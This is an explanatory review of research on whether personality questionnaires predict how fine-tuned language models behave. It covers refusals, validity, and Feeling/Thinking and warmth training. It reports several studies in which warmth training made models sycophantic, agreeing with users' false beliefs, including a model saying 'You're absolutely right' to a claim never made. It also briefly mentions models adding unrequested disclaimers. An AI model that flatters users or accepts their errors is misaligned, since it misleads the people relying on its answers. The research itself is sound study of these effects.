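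A few refusals can distort the score on a short personality scale. In the invented extraversion example near the start, the eight answers averaged 3.6. Suppose a sibling model gives the same answers but refuses the items on being reserved, assertive and shy. Its remaining five answers average 4.2, so a tester would report a gap of 0.6 points between the two models even though they agreed on every item they both answered.

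Refusals can also remove much of a scale's protection against a model that agrees with everything. Here, two of the three missing items are reversed. The full scale has five normal and three reversed items, so a lean towards high ratings adds a quarter of its size to the score (2/8). With the remaining four normal items and one reversed item, it adds three fifths (3/5).

Testers have no neutral way to handle missing answers. Dropping the refused items leaves the selection problem, and scoring each refusal as a 3 makes a model that refuses every item look average. Pressing for an answer usually lowers the refusal rate. Wang and colleagues found that most of their models refused less when the instruction demanded a single letter, but Llama-2-chat 7B was an exception, so the same instruction can leave two fine-tunes of the same base model with different missing answers. The UGI leaderboard's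 maker considered removing the "neutral" option from a planned political test because models might use it to avoid answering. This would yield more answers, but some would be the forced choices that Röttger and colleagues distrust.

A model that declines a question about abortion however a user asks it may also have no suppressed opinion to recover, since declining is its behaviour on that question. The safest course is to report each sibling's refusal rate next to its score and compare scores only on the items that both answered, although the comparison then covers fewer subjects.

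### How directly the data explain refusals

A model trained on answers that decline requests learns to decline similar ones, so Kim and Kim could change one sentence in 256 examples and measure the result on a single base. Personality has no equivalent sentence to change. An Alpaca answer about a recipe doesn't rate the model's own sociability, so a researcher has to assume that something in its tone will carry over to a questionnaire. The attempts to instil personality through essays and MBTI-style answers often failed, even though researchers had chosen the data for that purpose.

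However, how often a model refuses does not depend only on the examples of refusals in its training data. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports refusal counts before and after training meant to change models' tone. On 14,000 medical questions, a 70B Llama model's refusals fell from 633 to 50 after training for warmth and rose to 710 after training for coldness. Mistral Small's refusals instead rose after training for warmth, from 94 to 261 on a set of questions about common misconceptions.

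Some of these changes may come from the counting method, which searched for phrases such as "I cannot" and "as an AI". A warmer model might decline in words that the search misses, or use one of those phrases in a helpful answer. But if the counts are roughly right, two fine-tunes of the same base model can differ in how often they refuse because one developer wanted a friendlier assistant. Labelling the refusals in both training sets would not reveal that cause, so a researcher would also have to compare the tone of the ordinary answers.

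## Whether test scores predict how a fine-tune behaves

Unlike a refusal count, a personality questionnaire does not measure behaviour. If Vicuna scores higher than Llama-2-chat on agreeableness, users will notice only if its responses to them also differ.

### Reliable scores and valid scores

A score can be reliable, meaning repeatable, without being a valid measure of the trait. For example, a model that answers 4 to every item gets the same score every time, but we can't learn anything about its character from that score.

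A psychological test has convergent validity if its scores correlate with scores on related tests as theory predicts. It has predictive validity if its scores forecast behaviour, as a hiring test should forecast job performance, and ecological validity if they forecast behaviour in ordinary life outside the test. A difference between two fine-tunes' scores has practical meaning only if the test has predictive or ecological validity for models like them.

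Poor reliability limits how well a score can predict anything:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the behaviour measure)

When two measures have reliabilities of 0.81 and 0.64, even a perfect relationship between them would appear as a correlation of only 0.72. Higher reliability raises this limit, but two reliable measures can still be unrelated.

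In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) found an average correlation of only 0.09 between models' descriptions of themselves on a questionnaire and people's ratings of their writing. The questionnaire has 300 items about things chat models do, such as adding disclaimers nobody asked for, and each of the 25 models took it 30 times. The items formed five very internally consistent scales (an alpha of at least 0.93, where 1 is the maximum). Contreras then had 151 people rate 2,500 samples of the models' writing. Verbosity had the highest correlation with the ratings, at 0.40, when the ratings' reliability limited the possible correlation to about 0.56.

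A panel of language models also rated the samples. For responsiveness, the self-descriptions correlated 0.53 with the panel's ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. A study that uses one language model to judge another could therefore overstate a questionnaire's validity.

### Tests of sexism, racism and morality

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) checked both reliability and validity in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* They gave 17 models a 22-item sexism test, an 8-item racism test and the 30-item Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the predecessor of the MFQ-2. The models included Llama 3.1 at 8B and 70B, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral 7B v0.3.

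The researchers changed the prompts in three ways and counted how many answers stayed the same. When they rephrased the items, most models were about as consistent as the 144 people who took both versions. Changing "Your answer:" to "Your answer?" left at least three quarters of most models' answers unchanged. Reversing the order of the options changed many more answers. On the sexism test, Llama 3.1 8B kept 27% of its answers, Mistral 7B 31% and Llama 3.1 70B 78%.

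Scores on different tests correlated roughly as they do in people. Sexism correlated with racism (0.47), benevolent sexism with respect for authority (0.43), and hostile sexism negatively with fairness (−0.37). Jung and colleagues say this confirms the expected relationships, but with only 17 models, none of these correlations reaches the size of about 0.49 needed to be distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level.

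To measure behaviour, they gave the models a task related to each test:

- For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for "Kelly" and "Joseph", and the researchers compared how often gender-stereotyped words appeared in each set.
- For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to users who differed only in saying they were black or white. The score was the gap in the areas' income, employment and similar measures.
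- For morality, the models gave advice on everyday dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged whether the advice favoured a given moral foundation.

None of the tests predicted behaviour well. Correlations between test scores and behaviour were at best weakly positive for every subject, and for sexism and racism they were all negative, some strongly. Models with low scores for prejudice therefore often showed more of it in the tasks. Jung and colleagues suggest that a statement such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. If so, a fine-tune could learn to reject sexist statements without changing how it writes about women.

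The behaviour measures also have validity problems. The list of stereotypically female words includes "her" and "him" but not "his", so the count includes "her work" in a letter about Kelly but not "his work" in one about Joseph. This makes any model look more sexist. The housing gap grew with size in the Qwen 2.5 family, from 0.86 at 7B to 3.21 at 72B, and was almost zero for the smallest Gemma model. Part of this trend may reflect larger models' greater knowledge, since a model that knows little about Chicago's neighbourhoods can't steer people between them. If larger models are also better at recognising a racism test, size alone could produce a negative correlation between test scores and the housing gap.

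Comparing siblings of the same size would largely remove that problem, but the study has little data for this comparison. Its only community fine-tune was Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on data from psychology experiments. Centaur completed the questionnaires but followed instructions too poorly to finish the behaviour tasks.

### Broad traits and specific intentions

The Big Five may predict behaviour poorly even in people. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that correlations between people's broad traits and specific actions rarely exceed about 0.20. A weak relationship between models' test scores and their behaviour therefore doesn't prove that models are less consistent than people.

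*The Personality Illusion*, an earlier paper by the same team (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025), compared 12 instruct models' test scores with their behaviour in tasks such as a card game that measures risk-taking. The relationship looked close to random. About 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and only 52% of those were in the direction expected from people. Prompting the models to be agreeable raised their agreeableness scores sharply but had no measurable effect on how often they gave in to a user's opinion.

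Kocielnik and colleagues then replaced general statements with questions about the task itself, such as whether the model intended to flip cards carefully in this game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation between answers and behavior was 0.40 for risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy (giving in to a user's opinion), compared with only 0.06 to 0.07 for the best Big Five traits. When they were in separate conversations, the correlation for sycophancy disappeared, so the model had probably been following its earlier answers.

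These correlations describe how one model's answers and actions vary together as the tester changes its temperature and system message. They don't show whether a fine-tune that scores higher on agreeableness than another also behaves more agreeably. Contreras and Jung and colleagues compared different models and found little or no useful relationship between scores and behaviour. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports poor results for both kinds of comparison. For several traits, higher self-ratings went with less of the matching behaviour.

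### Training models towards Feeling or Thinking

Training gives a better chance of seeing scores and behaviour change together. In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two variants of each of four instruct models, one towards the Feeling side of the MBTI and one towards Thinking. (This is not the Liu group that trained students on teachers' answers.) Both variants were trained with DPO on the same 12,159 pairs of answers from the Machine Mindset data, with the Feeling answer as the chosen one for the Feeling variant and the rejected one for the Thinking variant.

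| Model | Feeling answers before training | Feeling variant | Thinking variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.0% | 82.6% | 39.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 58.7% | 39.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 39.1% | 54.3% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.8% | 56.5% | 41.3% |

The questionnaire has 46 items, so the smallest shift, in the Thinking variant of Llama 3.1 8B, amounts to two answers. Scores on three ability tests hardly changed, so a general loss of ability is unlikely to explain what followed.

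Liu and colleagues tested behaviour at three levels. At the first, the models interpreted a situation, for example by deciding whether an indirect reply meant yes, no or something unclear. At the second, they made decisions alone, such as choosing between two gambling machines after seeing a few results from each. At the third, they took part in exchanges, such as responding to a film recommendation. The next table shows the gap between each model's two variants in percentage points. A positive number means the Feeling variant gave the response more often.

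| Model | Feeling answers on the questionnaire | Called a reply unclear | Chose the machine with more past results | Asked for more information about a film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 43.5 | 69.7 | 52.9 | 68.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6 | 57.6 | 34.5 | 63.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 23.9 | 5.3 | 17.5 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.2 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

Scores and behaviour moved in the same direction in every model, but the size of the shift in scores poorly predicted the size of the shift in behaviour. Llama 3.1 8B had a smaller questionnaire gap than Qwen2.5 3B but a far larger gap in all three tasks.

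These tasks also may not measure Feeling. The Feeling variants asked more questions and committed themselves less, which looks more like caution than empathy. In the machine task, machine A came with one past result and machine B with three, so a habit of picking B would look the same as a preference for the machine with more past results. In a choice between two lotteries labelled A and B, Feeling training increased choices of B in all four models, and Thinking training increased choices of A. The other two tasks in the table used words as answers, so they are better evidence of a change in behaviour.

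### Under opposing instructions

Liu and colleagues then told each variant to adopt the opposite preference. They call an effect "retained" if the variant's behaviour still differed from the original model's in the same direction as it had after training, and "reversed" if it differed in the opposite direction. The effect was retained in 73.9% of 138 comparisons and reversed in 26.1%.

The retained share is somewhat inflated because it includes cases with no shift to retain. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, chose the faster route in every travel question before training, after training and under every instruction. Leaving out about 26 such cases lowers the share to roughly 68%, compared with about half by chance.

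Comparing the trained variant with the original model under the same instruction is more informative. The table shows this comparison for Llama 3.2 3B, with both versions told to prefer Thinking.

| Measure | Original model | Feeling variant |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling answers on the questionnaire | 8.7% | 10.9% |
| Called a reply unclear | 3.3% | 33.2% |
| Asked for more information about a film | 10.1% | 56.3% |

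The two models' questionnaire scores differ by only one answer, but the models behave very differently. A system message can therefore hide an effect of fine-tuning from a questionnaire without removing it from the model's behaviour, so two fine-tunes of the same base model may behave differently even if their scores match under a strong system message.

### Training models to be warmer

A questionnaire can also miss a change that none of its questions cover. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to sound friendlier: Llama 3.1 at 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o. They took 1,617 conversations from a public ShareGPT collection, the same kind of data that LMSYS used for Vicuna. They used GPT-4o to rewrite ChatGPT's 3,667 answers to be more caring and personal while keeping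 the facts unchanged, then trained the five models on the new answers through SFT.

The researchers measured warmth from the models' writing. GPT-2 estimated how likely a text was after an opening such as "My friend said" and after one such as "The stranger said", and

warmth = log P(text | warm opening) − log P(text | cold opening)

Warmth rose steeply over two passes through the data, so they compared the models at that point with the originals.

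Ibrahim and colleagues tested models before and after warmth training with questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. Warmth training raised them by 7.4 percentage points on average, with the largest increase in medicine (8.6 points). When the researchers added a false belief to each question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London," the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. When a user expressed sadness, with or without a false belief, the gap was 11.9 points.

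To check whether any retraining would have raised error rates, the researchers trained Qwen, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. They were more accurate than the warm models in every condition, significantly so in 79% of them. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU.

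The comparison makes it unlikely that retraining alone explains the effect, but the warmth training may have taught more than kindness. GPT-4o's instructions included validating the user's feelings, and some of the rewritten answers may have taught the models to agree with users as well. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, includes an example in which the warm Mistral model was asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000. The model apologised for an earlier mix-up and told the user "You're absolutely right", though the user had claimed nothing. It then gave the wrong answer, John Swinney.

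The BFI has an item on whether a model is considerate, but none on whether it will accept that London is the capital of France. If warmth training raised a model's agreeableness score, a tester might well see the change as harmless or even welcome. Ibrahim and colleagues did not give the models a questionnaire, so it is unknown whether the score would rise.

### Why Vicuna and Dolphin may differ

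Test scores and behaviour changed together most clearly when researchers trained a model toward one trait and kept everything else the same. Every pair in the Feeling data favoured the same side, and every rewritten answer in the warmth data had the same tone. Such training can shift both self-descriptions and actions, even if neither causes the other. Among ordinary models, which differ in many ways, the relationship was weak, absent or negative.

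Vicuna and Dolphin are closer to ordinary models in this respect. Vicuna learned from ChatGPT's answers to whatever users asked, in whatever tone ChatGPT used. Hartford filtered Dolphin's data for compliance, which should affect refusals directly, but it is unclear how it would affect extraversion or openness. The Feeling and warmth experiments, like the PCT experiments by Kamal and colleagues, started from instruct models. Vicuna and Dolphin started from base models, so the effects of the Feeling and warmth experiments may not carry over to them.

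The warmth experiment probably generalizes better than the questionnaire results, because it doesn't depend on test scores predicting behaviour. It used SFT on ShareGPT conversations and showed that the tone of the answers in them can affect accuracy. Someone comparing Vicuna with Llama-2-chat could repeat the false-belief questions on both models without giving either a personality test.

Testing the questionnaires themselves would take many more siblings. With only two, the higher-scoring model has an even chance of also showing more of the behaviour. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of r at the 5% level, a researcher needs about

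number of models = 3 + (2.8 / z)², where z = ½ log[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

That is 47 fine-tunes of a single base for a correlation of 0.40, and 194 for the 0.20 typical of broad traits in people.
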